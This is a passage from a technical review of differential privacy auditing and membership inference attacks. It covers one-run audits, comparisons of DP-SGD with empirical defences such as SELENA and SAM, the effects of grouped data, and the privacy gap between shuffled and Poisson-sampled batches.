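Establishing low error rates takes many more models. If an attacker is right in all 2,000 trials, the 90% lower confidence bound on ε is only 5.6 to 6.25, depending on the type of interval. An audit of that size therefore can't refute a claim of ε = 8, even if the training procedure exposes the canary every time. Refuting it would take about 22,000 models by the same calculation.

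Sampling error also lowers the floor on ε for the cautious attacker who accused 201 members and one non-member, from the 5.3 given by the raw rates to about 3.5 at 95% confidence. One false accusation in 1,000 is compatible with a true FPR as high as about 0.56%, and the lower figure allows for this and for sampling error in the TPR.

Auditors can also introduce errors by trying a range of thresholds, keeping the one with the highest floor and reporting it at the original confidence level, as many do. The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Dorseuil and colleagues simulated this practice on a Gaussian release whose true privacy level they knew. Floors reported at 95% confidence should exceed the true value at most 5% of the time, but they did so in up to 19.4% of audits. Collecting more samples made the problem worse.

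The simplest fix is to choose the threshold on one part of the scores and compute the floor on the rest. Dorseuil and colleagues recommend a variant that splits the scores into five parts, uses each in turn to choose a threshold, and tightens the confidence level to account for the five attempts. When they recomputed published audits with valid methods, the floors fell by 5% to 93%. The largest fall was in the audit from *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, where the average floor for a proven ε of 1 dropped from 0.54 to 0.04. Floors fell partly because the valid methods are conservative. In the simulations, they were wrong far less often than the permitted 5%.

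### Audits in a single training run

Training thousands of copies of a large model is infeasible. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski's *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) replaces many runs with many canaries. The auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains once, and ranks the canaries by score. The auditor then guesses "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and may abstain on those in between.

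Under ε-differential privacy, each guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is the generic bound restated as accuracy. However, the guesses aren't independent, because they all concern the same model. Steinke and colleagues proved that, as long as the coin tosses are independent, the number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given total than if each guess were independently right with that maximum probability. This result needs a correction if δ is above zero. In an idealised case where 98.2% of 10,000 guesses are right, the 95% confidence lower bound on ε is 3.87, close to the true value of 4.

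They then audited an image classifier trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 canaries among 50,000 records. The auditor could see every training step and insert artificial gradients. The audit gave lower bounds on ε of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for proven values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76% at ε = 8. The lower bounds came from trying several numbers of guesses and keeping the best result. In Dorseuil and colleagues' reproduction, replacing this with a valid method reduced the lower bound by 34% at ε = 1 and by 13% at ε = 8.

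The number of canaries limits the lower bound on ε that such an audit can report. *UniAud* (2025) notes that this bound is largest when every guess is right. With 5,000 correct guesses out of 5,000, it is about 7.4.

Adding canaries doesn't always close the gap between the ε an audit measures and the true ε. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) describes three algorithms that have no finite ε but appear almost harmless in a one-run audit.

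- One algorithm publishes a single randomly chosen record. The auditor learns about one canary and has to guess about all the others.
- Another publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and nothing otherwise. If the probability is 1%, the auditor's expected accuracy is 50.5%.
- A third treats each record as a 0 or a 1 and publishes only whether the total is odd or even. Anyone who knows all the other records can work out the last one, but the auditor has randomised them all and learns nothing about any of them.

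The classic audit can expose the first and third algorithms by fixing the other records and repeating the run. An auditor who can do only a few runs will usually miss the second, whichever method they use. Keinan and colleagues think the main obstacle for DP-SGD is interference between canaries, which is also the problem with the odd-or-even algorithm.

Better auditing methods and stronger attacks can narrow the gap between the floor and the true ε. In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report floors close to the true value for several private algorithms, including cases with δ above zero where earlier one-run audits had always fallen short. In *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025), changing the attack raised the floors for CIFAR-10 models trained with DP-SGD by up to three times. A high floor from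 a single run is therefore evidence of leakage at the stated confidence, while a low one may mean only that the attack or the canaries were weak.

### What a measured advantage can prove

A measured advantage can refute a claimed ε. If the developer of the undefended CIFAR-100 network had claimed ε = 1 for replacing a record, the generic bound would cap any attacker's advantage at 0.46, so an advantage of 0.90 would mean that the proof or the code was wrong. The dropout network's advantage of 0.22 is consistent with ε = 1, but also with ε = 10 or no guarantee at all.

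To refute a claimed ε, the floor must exceed it after allowing for sampling error, and both values must use the same definition of neighbouring datasets. The members and non-members must also come from the same population. Erlingsson and colleagues imagine training images that all begin with a 0 pixel and test images that all begin with a 1. An attacker could separate them perfectly without looking at the model, so the resulting advantage of 1 would not measure how much the model leaks. Audits avoid this problem by comparing models trained with and without the same record.

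A measured advantage can also show that an empirical defence fails. If a designer reports that attackers do no better than guessing, one attack with a clearly positive advantage refutes the claim without any conversion to ε. The conversion is useful only when someone claims that a defence matches a particular guarantee. For example, dropout on CIFAR-100 can't be as private as a model with a replacement ε of 0.1, because the attack implies a replacement ε of at least 0.44.

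## Comparing defences with a differentially private model of equal accuracy

An evaluator can also skip the conversion to ε and compare the defences directly. They train one model with the empirical defence and another with DP-SGD, adjust the DP-SGD noise until the two are about equally accurate, and attack both. The accuracies have to match because any method can lower an attacker's success by making the model less accurate.

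Which defence does better depends on which records the evaluator counts. When researchers averaged over all records, ordinary techniques for reducing overfitting beat DP-SGD. When they tested the most exposed records and tuned DP-SGD carefully, it beat all five empirical defences they tried, but its ε was so large that the generic bound ruled out no level of membership advantage.

### The case for ordinary training techniques

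In 2019 Jayaraman and Evans found that DP-SGD models with an ε of 100 or even 1,000 resisted the known attacks fairly well, although differential privacy guarantees almost nothing at such values. Liu, Oya and Kerschbaum (2021), in *Generalization Techniques Empirically Outperform Differential Privacy against Membership Inference*, asked whether a developer who wants only this empirical protection could get it with less loss of accuracy.

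They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 25,000 training images each, and a ResNet-50 pretrained on the public ImageNet dataset. Each run lasted 15 epochs and was repeated ten times. They attacked the model after every epoch, which gave each training method a curve of accuracy against privacy and made early stopping available to all of them. The two attacks, Yeom's loss threshold and Salem's single shadow model, gave similar results. Comparing only the finished models would have been misleading, because the method that leaked most after the last epoch had the best curve.

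On CIFAR-100, ordinary training reached 81% accuracy. Liu and colleagues then added noise, and ε fell from about 186,000 to about 7,000 as σ rose from 0.01 to 0.05. More noise made the attack less successful but also made the model less accurate. For almost every noisy model, some model trained without noise and stopped at an earlier pass was at least as accurate and at least as resistant to the attack. The best version of DP-SGD had σ = 0, so it clipped gradients but had no finite ε.

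Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) had the best curve, ahead of dropout and a penalty on large weights. SAM looks for weights that still give a low loss when they change slightly. With clipped gradients, it beat DP-SGD in the range of accuracies where both had results. Adding noise to SAM made its curve worse.

On CIFAR-10, which is easier, DP-SGD reached about 86% accuracy at ε = 3 while the attacker did no better than guessing. SAM with clipping still had the better curve.

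Matching whole curves handles accuracy fairly, but the comparison is weaker on privacy because it relies on the loss-threshold attack. When Carlini and colleagues tested that attack, it identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Two models that resist it equally well may differ greatly in how many records a stronger attacker can identify with confidence.

The settings also put DP-SGD at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues used batches of 32 photographs, although the standard way to limit the effect of noise is to use much larger batches. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, and DP-SGD adds noise to the update for each one. At σ = 0.05, the noise in a single step is about eight times the maximum length of the sum of 32 clipped gradients. A larger batch needs more noise for the same ε, but the sum of the gradients grows faster than the noise.

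Liu and colleagues looked beyond the average by counting outliers, which they define as records that the attack classified correctly in all ten runs. At a given accuracy, every method had about the same share of outliers overall, but DP-SGD had more than SAM among members and fewer among non-members. They call this a serious privacy issue, since it is usually worse to be exposed as a member.

The count doesn't really establish that the records are exposed. A loss threshold always labels an easy photograph "member", which is correct whenever the photograph was in the training set. An attack that labelled records "member" more often against DP-SGD would produce the same pattern. To tell whether a record is exposed or just easy, an evaluator needs models trained without it.

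### A comparison at unequal accuracy

Khalil and colleagues, whose tests of dropout and weight penalties on CIFAR-10 appeared earlier, also trained models with DP-SGD. Their results for shopping records show the usual mistake in comparing defences with differentially private models.

| Training technique | Test accuracy | Advantage | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 0.139 | 1,201 |
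| Early stopping | 89.6% | 0.104 | 200 |
| Mild penalty and 25% dropout | 87.1% | 0.037 | 1,489 |
| Strong penalty | 76.2% | 0.017 | 1,207 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 2.38 | 61.2% | 0.007 | 3,507 |

They conclude that a mild penalty with dropout comes close to the protection of differential privacy with much better accuracy. The table supports that for this particular DP-SGD model. But a developer who can't accept its 61% accuracy at ε = 2.38 would reduce the noise until accuracy reached about 87%, and the table doesn't show how much the resulting model would leak.

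One pair of models in the CIFAR-10 results has nearly equal accuracy. A strong weight penalty gave 59.7% accuracy and a membership advantage of 0.008, and DP-SGD gave 59.6% and 0.005. The attacks were barely better than guessing against both, but both models were about 28 points less accurate than the undefended one, so the comparison is weak evidence about models accurate enough to be useful. DP-SGD took more than twice as long to train.

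### Testing the most exposed records

Aerni and colleagues designed a protocol to fix three faults they saw in evaluations of empirical defences: overlooking the most vulnerable records, using weak attacks, and avoiding comparison with a practical version of DP-SGD. In the blog post *Paper highlight*, the privacy consultant Ted describes the third fault as a baseline that seems "set up to make it fail", because papers leave out known improvements to DP-SGD and choose an ε that ruins accuracy.

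The "name and shame" defence exploits the first fault. Aerni and colleagues needed 20,000 models to find that LiRA identified one CIFAR-10 photograph 99.9% of the time, compared with about 4% of members overall. Each photograph was left out of the training data for about 10,000 of the models, so an FPR of 0.1% allowed about ten false positives. Training that many models for every defence would be impractical.

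Aerni and colleagues use 500 canaries to stand in for the most exposed records. They trained 64 models per defence, with each canary in the training data of about half of them. This gives 32,000 model-canary pairs per defence. The canary is a non-member in about 16,000 of these, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to about 16 false accusations, which is enough to measure. The pooled rate is a fair estimate for the worst-off record only if the canaries are about as exposed as that record would be.

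A canary that exposes one defence may be useless against another, so the canaries were chosen separately for each. Mislabelled photographs, the usual choice, don't work well against SELENA. The student's target for each photograph comes from teachers that weren't trained on it, so they will label a mislabelled cat as a cat.

The weakness appears when the dataset contains two near-duplicates with the same wrong label. A teacher trained on the first copy memorises the wrong label and passes it to the student as the target for the second copy. The student has then learned something it could only have learned if the first copy was in the data. Aerni and colleagues also adapted the attack to each defence.

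The five defences were HAMP, RelaxLoss, SELENA, distillation with synthetic data, and self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to represent images without labels. All had to reach at least 88% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. For DP-SGD, Aerni and colleagues adopted the published improvements and lowered the noise until accuracy was competitive, without regard to ε.

### What the equal-accuracy test found

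None of the five defences did as well as DP-SGD. On Ted's reading of the results, the new protocol found between 7 and 53 times as much leakage in the empirical defences as the original evaluations had.

Distillation with synthetic data protected membership poorly, even though its final model is never trained on a real photograph. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack identified 72.2% of the canaries in the teacher's training data. For SELENA, it identified 52.7% once the mislabelled photographs had near-duplicates. A TPR of 72.2% at that FPR implies an ε of at least 6.6, before allowing for sampling error, so this form of distillation can't be as private as a DP-SGD model with a proven ε of 3.

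A DP-SGD model with an ε above 3,000 leaked about a tenth as much as the best of the five defences. Another, with 91% accuracy and an ε above 100 million, leaked at least 5.5 times less than the defences of similar accuracy.

### A strong competitor with an empty guarantee

At ε = 3,000, differential privacy allows one record to make an outcome of training 10^1303 times as likely. At ε = 100 million, the factor has more than 43 million digits. The generic bound on advantage is effectively 1 in both cases. Even under the tighter analysis of Gaussian noise, the limit for a single release with ε = 3,000 would differ from 1 only after hundreds of decimal places.

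The bound therefore played no part in the result of Aerni and colleagues' comparison, since DP-SGD would have performed just as well without a privacy proof. At these noise levels DP-SGD is itself an empirical defence. The evidence for it, like the evidence for SELENA, is that the attacks people tried did not succeed very often.

It is only partly clear why DP-SGD with so little noise works so well. One reason is that the proof covers an attacker who sees every training step and a record whose gradient always points in the worst possible direction, while Aerni's attacker sees only the finished model. Clipping probably matters as well. A mislabelled photograph keeps producing large gradients because the rest of the data contradicts it, and clipping limits how much it can change the model at each step, even when the noise is negligible. That would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that clipping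 without noise was the best version of DP-SGD on their measure, although they measured average leakage, not the leakage of canaries.

The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because early stopping and SAM may protect the typical record as well as DP-SGD does and still leave a few unusual records exposed. Liu and colleagues didn't test canaries, and Aerni and colleagues didn't test SAM, so neither study compared SAM with DP-SGD on canaries.

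Ted concludes that DP-SGD may be worth using even for someone who cares only about attacks that work in practice, because a very large ε still seems much better than an infinite one. Unlike the other defences, DP-SGD also lets a developer who later wants a guarantee add noise until ε becomes meaningful, though this lowers accuracy. SELENA, for example, has no setting that provides a guarantee.

He also offers an explanation for the earlier evaluations. Someone who proposes an empirical defence has no incentive to strengthen the attack or the baseline, since doing so can only make the defence look worse and the paper harder to publish. Extra work on a differentially private method, by contrast, can only tighten its proven ε. Critics of empirical defences have the opposite incentive, but a successful attack is evidence whoever runs it, while the strength of the evidence from a failed attack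 depends on how much effort went into it.

### How far the result extends

Aerni and colleagues tested fairly small networks on one dataset of small photographs. DP-SGD's lead might shrink on harder tasks, where noise reduces accuracy more. Liu and colleagues' ε on CIFAR-100 was already 7,000 at their highest noise level, although better tuning might have improved the result.

Near 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, DP-SGD also leaks the membership of canaries, so a developer who needs the last few points of accuracy can't count on the protection it gives at lower accuracy.

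The choice of canaries is a matter of judgement. If a defence has a weakness that nobody thought to test, its figure is too low. This applies to DP-SGD as much as to the other defences. Mislabelled photographs may make DP-SGD look better than it is, if clipping is especially good at suppressing records with large gradients. Using a different canary for each defence is the right way to look for the worst case, but the percentages then refer to different records.

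Dropout and stacking, the two defences from Salem and colleagues, were not among the five, so these results do not show how a network with dropout would compare with DP-SGD at equal accuracy.

### Later benchmarks

Some newer tests on canaries are consistent with the ranking. In Rita and colleagues' experiments on mislabelled photographs, LiRA identified more than five times as many members under RelaxLoss as under DP-SGD.

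*Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) tested DP-SGD across noise levels without comparing it with another defence. It ran LiRA and three related attacks, with 64 shadow models, on four test cases. The weakest noise, σ = 0.01, gave an ε above 100,000. At σ = 1, where ε was between about 6 and 9, all four attacks performed close to random guessing. The generic bound at ε = 6 is above 0.99, so here too it gave almost no information about how well the attacks could do.

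*DIME* (2026) reports the same for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Its new attack beat the strongest earlier one by 8 to 15 points of AUC on undefended models. On models trained with DP-SGD on 1,000 celebrity photographs, that attack and four others fell to near chance at ε = 1, 4 and 10. The paper overstates this result by calling DP-SGD a "complete defense". Keeping ε at 1 over 500 passes through only 1,000 photographs requires adding very heavy noise to the gradients, and every attack would also fail on a model that had learned almost nothing. The result can't be used to rank DP-SGD against other defences without considering the quality of the generated images.

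Conclusions about DP-SGD can change completely with the choice of attack. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* compares an ordinary CIFAR-100 model with one trained by DP-SGD. The evaluator sets each attack's threshold using knowledge of the true members.

| Attack | Attack accuracy, ordinary training | Attack accuracy, DP-SGD | TPR at 0.1% FPR, ordinary training | TPR at 0.1% FPR, DP-SGD |
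|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 74.2% | 52.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| RMIA | 75.3% | 66.7% | 9.4% | 0.1% |
| Confidence, one threshold per class | 81.9% | 70.3% | 8.7% | 3.1% |

An evaluator who ran only LiRA would report that DP-SGD had stopped the attack almost entirely, even though a simple threshold on the model's confidence was still right 70% of the time. LiRA probably failed because the benchmark trains only five shadow models for attacks that need them, which is far too few for LiRA. Guessing "member" whenever the model classifies a photograph correctly would also have beaten LiRA. That guess is right 64% of the time, because the DP-SGD model classified 95.7% of its training photographs correctly but only 67.7% of new ones.

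The DP-SGD model was also more accurate than the ordinary one, which classified only 62.3% of new photographs correctly. The noise must have been light, since the DP-SGD model still memorised most of its training data, and the ordinary model was clearly badly overfitted. Such a weak baseline makes DP-SGD look better than it should, whereas comparisons usually make it look worse than it should.

In the same benchmark, however, pretraining improved both test accuracy and resistance to membership inference without added noise. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 had a test accuracy of 61.9%, and the best attack was right 82.3% of the time. When the network was first trained on ImageNet, test accuracy rose to 81.5% and the best attack's accuracy fell to 72.6%. But DP-SGD can also start from a pretrained network, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so these results are a reason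 to pretrain and don't settle whether to add noise afterwards.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* argues that well-trained models need less protection than such tests suggest. Its attacker trains 256 shadow models and must set the threshold using them, without knowing the target's members. The developer uses stronger image augmentation, some dropout and a heavier weight penalty, and in some cases starts from a pretrained network. These steps weakened LiRA considerably while keeping or improving the model's accuracy. When at most one in ten candidates was a member, the candidates LiRA labelled as members were also much less likely to be members.

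The records that LiRA flagged at a very low FPR changed from one training run to the next, as earlier work that the paper cites found for six leading attacks. At an FPR of 0.1%, fewer than 40% of the records flagged in either of two runs were flagged in both. A developer therefore can't run one attack, remove the records it flags and assume that the exposed people are safe. Ranking records by LiRA's likelihood ratio was more stable, except for identifying the highest-ranked records from a single run.

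These results are rates over the whole dataset, and none of the models tested was trained with DP-SGD. The result for Rahmani and colleagues' best augmented model has the same limitation. LiRA identified only 0.18% of that model's members, which looks better than anything in Aerni and colleagues' test. But in a training set of 50,000, that is still 90 records, which could include a few people whom an attacker identifies almost every time. Testing whether augmentation and pretraining can replace noise would require putting canaries into a model that uses them and into a DP-SGD model of the same accuracy, then attacking both with enough shadow models for LiRA to work.

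## What the bound assumes about the data and the training run

In the comparison at equal accuracy, DP-SGD did well at values of ε so large that the generic bound ruled nothing out. At a smaller ε the bound does limit membership advantage, but only if members and non-members are independent draws from one population and ε describes the code that actually trained the model. Deployed models often fail one of these conditions. When the training records belong to one group, off-the-shelf attacks can far exceed the bound even though the privacy proof is correct. When the code forms its batches differently from how the proof assumes, the true ε can be more than five times the reported one.

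### Members who share a hospital

When a hospital trains a model, it uses its own patients' records, but the people whose membership an attacker tries to infer may be patients of other hospitals. Humphries and colleagues, who proved the generic bound for independent records, designed a membership game for this case.

1. The challenger picks one of several groups at random, such as one of the hospitals in a city.
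2. The challenger trains a model on n records from that group.
3. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, the attacker receives a record from the training set. On tails, the attacker receives a record from one of the other groups.
4. The attacker knows what each group's records look like, but not which group the challenger picked, and guesses "member" or "non-member".

The attacker still learns nothing about membership from the record alone, because every group is equally likely to supply it whichever way the coin lands. But the proof of the bound no longer works. It starts by swapping one record for another from the same population, which leaves two training sets that differ in a single record. In the new game, the attacker sees a patient's record and a model trained either on that patient's hospital or on a different one. Those two training sets differ in all n records, so ε-differential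 privacy bounds the ratio of probabilities only by e^(nε), which is useless for any realistic n.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that one hospital treats only heart patients and another treats none, with 10,000 patients each. One of them publishes its number of heart patients plus Laplace noise, typically about 100, which gives exactly ε = 0.01. The generic bound on membership advantage at that ε is 0.005. But the published number is close to either 10,000 or 0, so an attacker who receives a heart patient's record knows almost for certain whether that patient is a member.

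Differential privacy still holds in this example. If the hospital had left the patient out, the true count would have been 9,999, and the noise would have hidden the difference. The attacker learned which hospital published the number, which under the rules of the game revealed something about the patient. Humphries and colleagues stress that their results don't show that differential privacy is broken, because it limits the effect of a single record, and other records can still reveal something about that one.

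### Attacks on grouped data

They then measured how much this matters on real data by training small networks with differential privacy at many values of ε. They attacked these networks with the loss-threshold attack from Yeom's team and the shadow-model attack from Shokri's team, without adapting either attack to the groups.

The largest effect came from an artificial split, in which a clustering algorithm divided US census records into two clusters as unlike each other as possible. The researchers trained on 10,000 records from one cluster and took 10,000 non-members from the other. At ε = 1 and above, the advantage was close to 1, whereas the generic bound at ε = 1 is 0.46. On a smaller dataset about reoffending, the advantage was almost 1 at ε = 10.

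Splits that could occur in practice had weaker effects:

- **Heart patients.** Four institutions supplied between 123 and 303 records each. Training on one institution and testing against the other three gave a much higher advantage than mixing the four first.
- **Pupils.** Attacks also did better when all the members came from one of two Portuguese schools.
- **Hospital stays in Texas.** Members from a single health region were only moderately easier to identify than members from the whole state, although the relative increase was still large.
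- **Census extracts.** Two research groups had prepared data from the same US census in different ways. Using one extract for members and the other for non-members raised the advantage considerably, and DP-SGD did little to prevent it. Humphries and colleagues note that the noise needed for a given ε shrinks as the training set grows, so in a large dataset even a small ε leaves the group's features visible.

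In the heart data, the attack's membership advantage slightly exceeded the bound even after the researchers had mixed the data from the four institutions. They attribute this to sampling without replacement from a small pool, which makes members and non-members slightly dependent.

A skewed training set has a similar effect. When the training data contained only women, a model with ε = 0.01 leaked about as much as a model trained without differential privacy on an even mix of men and women. When at least three quarters were men, the attack could do worse than guessing. Income, which the model was trained to predict, was easier to predict for women, so non-members had lower losses than members and the attack mistook them for members. The developer would have seen no warning sign, because the model did almost equally well on its training data and on new data with the same skew.

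These attacks probably owe much of their success to recognising the group. A model trained on some of a hospital's patients also tends to have a lower loss on the hospital's patients who were left out of training. An attacker who only has to separate that hospital's patients from others can succeed this way. The attack puts the patients at risk, and the generic bound does not limit it.

### Linked records and the unit of protection

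Records can also be linked because they concern the same person. Differential privacy covers this case through a rule called group privacy. Each changed record multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records. The slack δ also grows.

The generic bound therefore weakens quickly for people with several records. The table shows it at δ = 0.

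| ε for one record | 1 record | 2 records | 5 records | 10 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.9999 | almost 1 |

A hospital that trains with ε = 1 per scan guarantees almost nothing to a patient with five scans in the training data. Near-duplicates cause the same problem, as they did for SELENA.

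The remedy is a larger unit of protection. The developer can combine everything one person contributed to a batch into a single gradient and clip that, so that ε applies to the whole person. This lowers accuracy, because there are fewer people than records to hide among. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) trains models on the Enron emails with a guarantee for each user and on a collection of mathematical web pages with a guarantee for each example. Two models with ε = 1 can therefore offer very different protection, and an evaluator has to know the unit before comparing them.

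### When members are rare

Yeom's game also assumes that half of the attacker's candidates are members. When members are rarer, an attack's advantage stays the same but its precision falls. The attack on Salem and colleagues' dropout network had a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.38, which gave a precision of 0.61 with equal numbers of members and non-members. If 100 of 1,000 candidates were members, it would flag 60 members and about 340 non-members, so its precision would fall to about 0.15 while its advantage stayed at 0.22. With one member in a hundred candidates, its precision would be under 2%. The attack on the undefended network would still have a precision of about two thirds with one member in ten.

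An attack can also have almost no advantage and still be nearly always right about the records it identifies as training members. Jayaraman and colleagues showed this with an attack that adds a little random noise to a record 100 times and counts how often the model's loss rises. The loss tends to be at a low point on a training record, so noise raises it more often than it does on other records. Their strongest attack, Morgan, combines this count with upper and lower limits on the loss.

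They compared Morgan with a plain loss threshold on a network trained on shopping records without differential privacy.

| Attack | Advantage | Precision, equal numbers | Precision, ten non-members per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.60 | 73% | 21% |
| Morgan | 0.001 | 98% | 97.5% |

Morgan identified only about ten of the 10,000 members, but its accusations were almost always right.

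The Morgan attack also worked on models trained with differential privacy. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its precision averaged 95% at ε = 10, although this varied a lot over five runs. At ε = 1 it averaged 71%, with even more variation. The generic bound allows such high precision because it limits the average advantage, which hardly changes when an attack labels only a handful of people as members.

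### Testing a model after someone else has trained it

Outsiders testing a commercial language model can't retrain it with and without a given document, so they usually treat documents published before the model's training cutoff as members and later ones as non-members. The two sets differ in topic and style, so an attack can tell them apart without detecting any memorisation.

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation as the causal effect that including a record in training has on the attacker's score for that record. Comparing old documents with new ones is then like comparing patients who chose a treatment with patients who didn't, because the groups may have differed from the start.

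The correction comes from medical statistics. The evaluator trains a classifier to estimate the probability π that a record is a member, using only the record and not the model under test. Each non-member then gets the weight π/(1 − π), so non-members that look like members count for more.

In one of their experiments, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on members that were 90% clean photographs and 10% photographs with added noise. Among the non-members the proportions were reversed. With equal numbers of members and non-members, a clean photograph has a 0.9 probability of being a member and gets a weight of 9, while a noisy one gets a weight of 1/9. Out of 1,000 non-members, the 100 clean ones then count as 900 and the 900 noisy ones as 100, which is the same mixture as among the members. The loss attack's AUC was 0.72 before the correction and 0.63 after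 it. It was 0.65 when non-members came from the same mixture as members.

The distortion was much larger for language. They fine-tuned a small language model, Pythia-70m, on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration and used titles from Donald Trump's second term as non-members. The raw AUC was above 0.95, but correction reduced it to about 0.6, close to the result when held-out Biden titles were the non-members. For Pythia-12b, a larger model whose training data are partly known, the correction removed most of the apparent memorisation of scientific papers and computer code.

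Another test used a linear model trained with DP-SGD on artificial data. Without the correction, the attack did better than the model's ε and δ allow for any attack, and an auditor could have concluded that the training code was faulty. With the correction, the attack stayed within the limit.

The correction fails if the two sets don't overlap. If every non-member mentions events after the cutoff and no member does, the classifier can always tell them apart, and there are no comparable non-members to give extra weight to. The theory also requires that no single training record changes the model much, which is not generally true of neural networks.

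Even and colleagues remove the group differences that Humphries and colleagues count as leakage. An evaluator checking a claimed ε should remove them, because the claim is about the effect of one record, but someone who wants to know what a stranger could conclude about a hospital's patients should leave them in.

### The batches that the code draws

The remaining conditions concern ε. The proof for DP-SGD usually assumes Poisson sampling, in which every record has the same small chance of entering each batch, independently of all other records and steps. Most training code instead shuffles the data and goes through it in batches of equal size. This is faster because it doesn't require random access to a dataset too large for memory, and because chips work best with batches of constant size.

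When Abadi and colleagues introduced DP-SGD, they wrote that efficient code would shuffle the data but that they assumed independent (Poisson) sampling to make the analysis easier. Many developers have since shuffled the data but reported the ε for Poisson sampling.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated the difference for one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with δ = 0.000001. They define neighbouring datasets as identical except that one has a blank, whose gradient is zero, in place of one record. For Poisson sampling, this is equivalent to adding or removing a record.

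| Noise σ | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

At σ = 0.5, the generic bound would be 0.75 for the reported ε and 0.99997 for the true one.

The fixed batch size explains part of the gap. Suppose every ordinary record pushes the sum of its batch down by 1, and the disputed record pushes it up by 1. With shuffling, a batch of b ordinary records sums to −b. The batch with the disputed record sums to −b + 2, or to −b + 1 if a blank has replaced it. Either total is higher than the other batches' totals, so with little noise an attacker can find that batch and then only has to judge whether its total is higher by 1 or by 2. With Poisson sampling, a blank doesn't take an ordinary record's place, so it doesn't affect any batch's sum.

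A developer who has already trained on shuffled data can still get a valid limit on membership advantage. Chua and colleagues prove that shuffling is never less private than processing the data in a fixed order. In a single fixed-order pass, each record affects one noisy sum, so the exact limit for a Gaussian release applies. At σ = 0.5, that limit is 2Φ(1) − 1, or 0.68.

The calculations of ε cover the worst case. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the gap appears in real training by auditing a small network trained on photographs of clothing, with shuffled batches and a reported ε of 1. With batches of 100, an auditor who could insert artificial gradients measured a lower bound on ε of 3.46, which refutes the reported value. With batches of 1,000, the lower bound was 0.96, which is consistent with it. Most violations appeared only with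 small batches and powerful auditors, but the guarantee is supposed to hold in those cases too.

Annamalai and colleagues found that 2.6% of public repositories for ordinary machine learning take shortcuts when shuffling, such as shuffling only part of the data at a time, or forming the batches first and then shuffling their order. For a reported ε of 0.1, these two shortcuts gave lower bounds on the actual ε of 0.29 and 1.00.

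*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by much the same team that did the calculations, showed that the gap persists over several passes through the data. It also describes how to do Poisson sampling on very large datasets by spreading the work over many machines. Even so, *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large-scale implementations still use shuffling. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) proves worst-case limits on how well shuffled DP-SGD can combine privacy with accuracy, and finds that they also apply to Poisson sampling up to constant factors.

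### Dividing by the number of records

A smaller mismatch comes from averaging the gradients. The usual proof covers their noisy sum, but most code then divides that sum by the batch size, or by the expected batch size, which depends on the number of records in the dataset. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* shows that this division can reveal whether a record is in the dataset.

In the simplest case, every batch contains the whole dataset. With 1,001 records, the noise in the averaged update is 0.1% smaller than with 1,000. This difference is too small to detect in one weight, but in a model with a million weights, an attacker who knows the other records can subtract their gradients and estimate the noise level to within about 0.07%. That estimate alone would give the attacker an advantage of about 0.5 after one step. This advantage grows with the number of weights and shrinks as the dataset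 grows.

In one example from the paper's analysis, an attacker who misses half of the members would have an FPR below 0.2, although the claimed guarantee implies a rate above 0.4. The paper also audits four published methods, three of them built on Meta's Opacus library, and finds more leakage than the claimed guarantees allow. The tests used small datasets because precise audits of large ones would take too much computation. The paper finds that the guarantee can still be significantly weaker than claimed for large datasets, although a bug report for Opacus had suggested that the problem is negligible there.

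Dividing by a number chosen without looking at the data fixes the problem, because further calculation that doesn't use the data again can't weaken differential privacy. The problem also disappears if neighbouring datasets have the same size, as they do when one record replaces another.

### Tuning, public pretraining and repeated fine-tuning

A reported ε often covers one training run, while the released model usually depends on several. Developers try different learning rates and noise levels and keep the best. If they judge the results on private data, the choice also depends on that data. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states the basic rule that the ε values of successive runs add up, as do the δ values. Twenty trial runs at ε = 1 on the same records could therefore total ε = 20.

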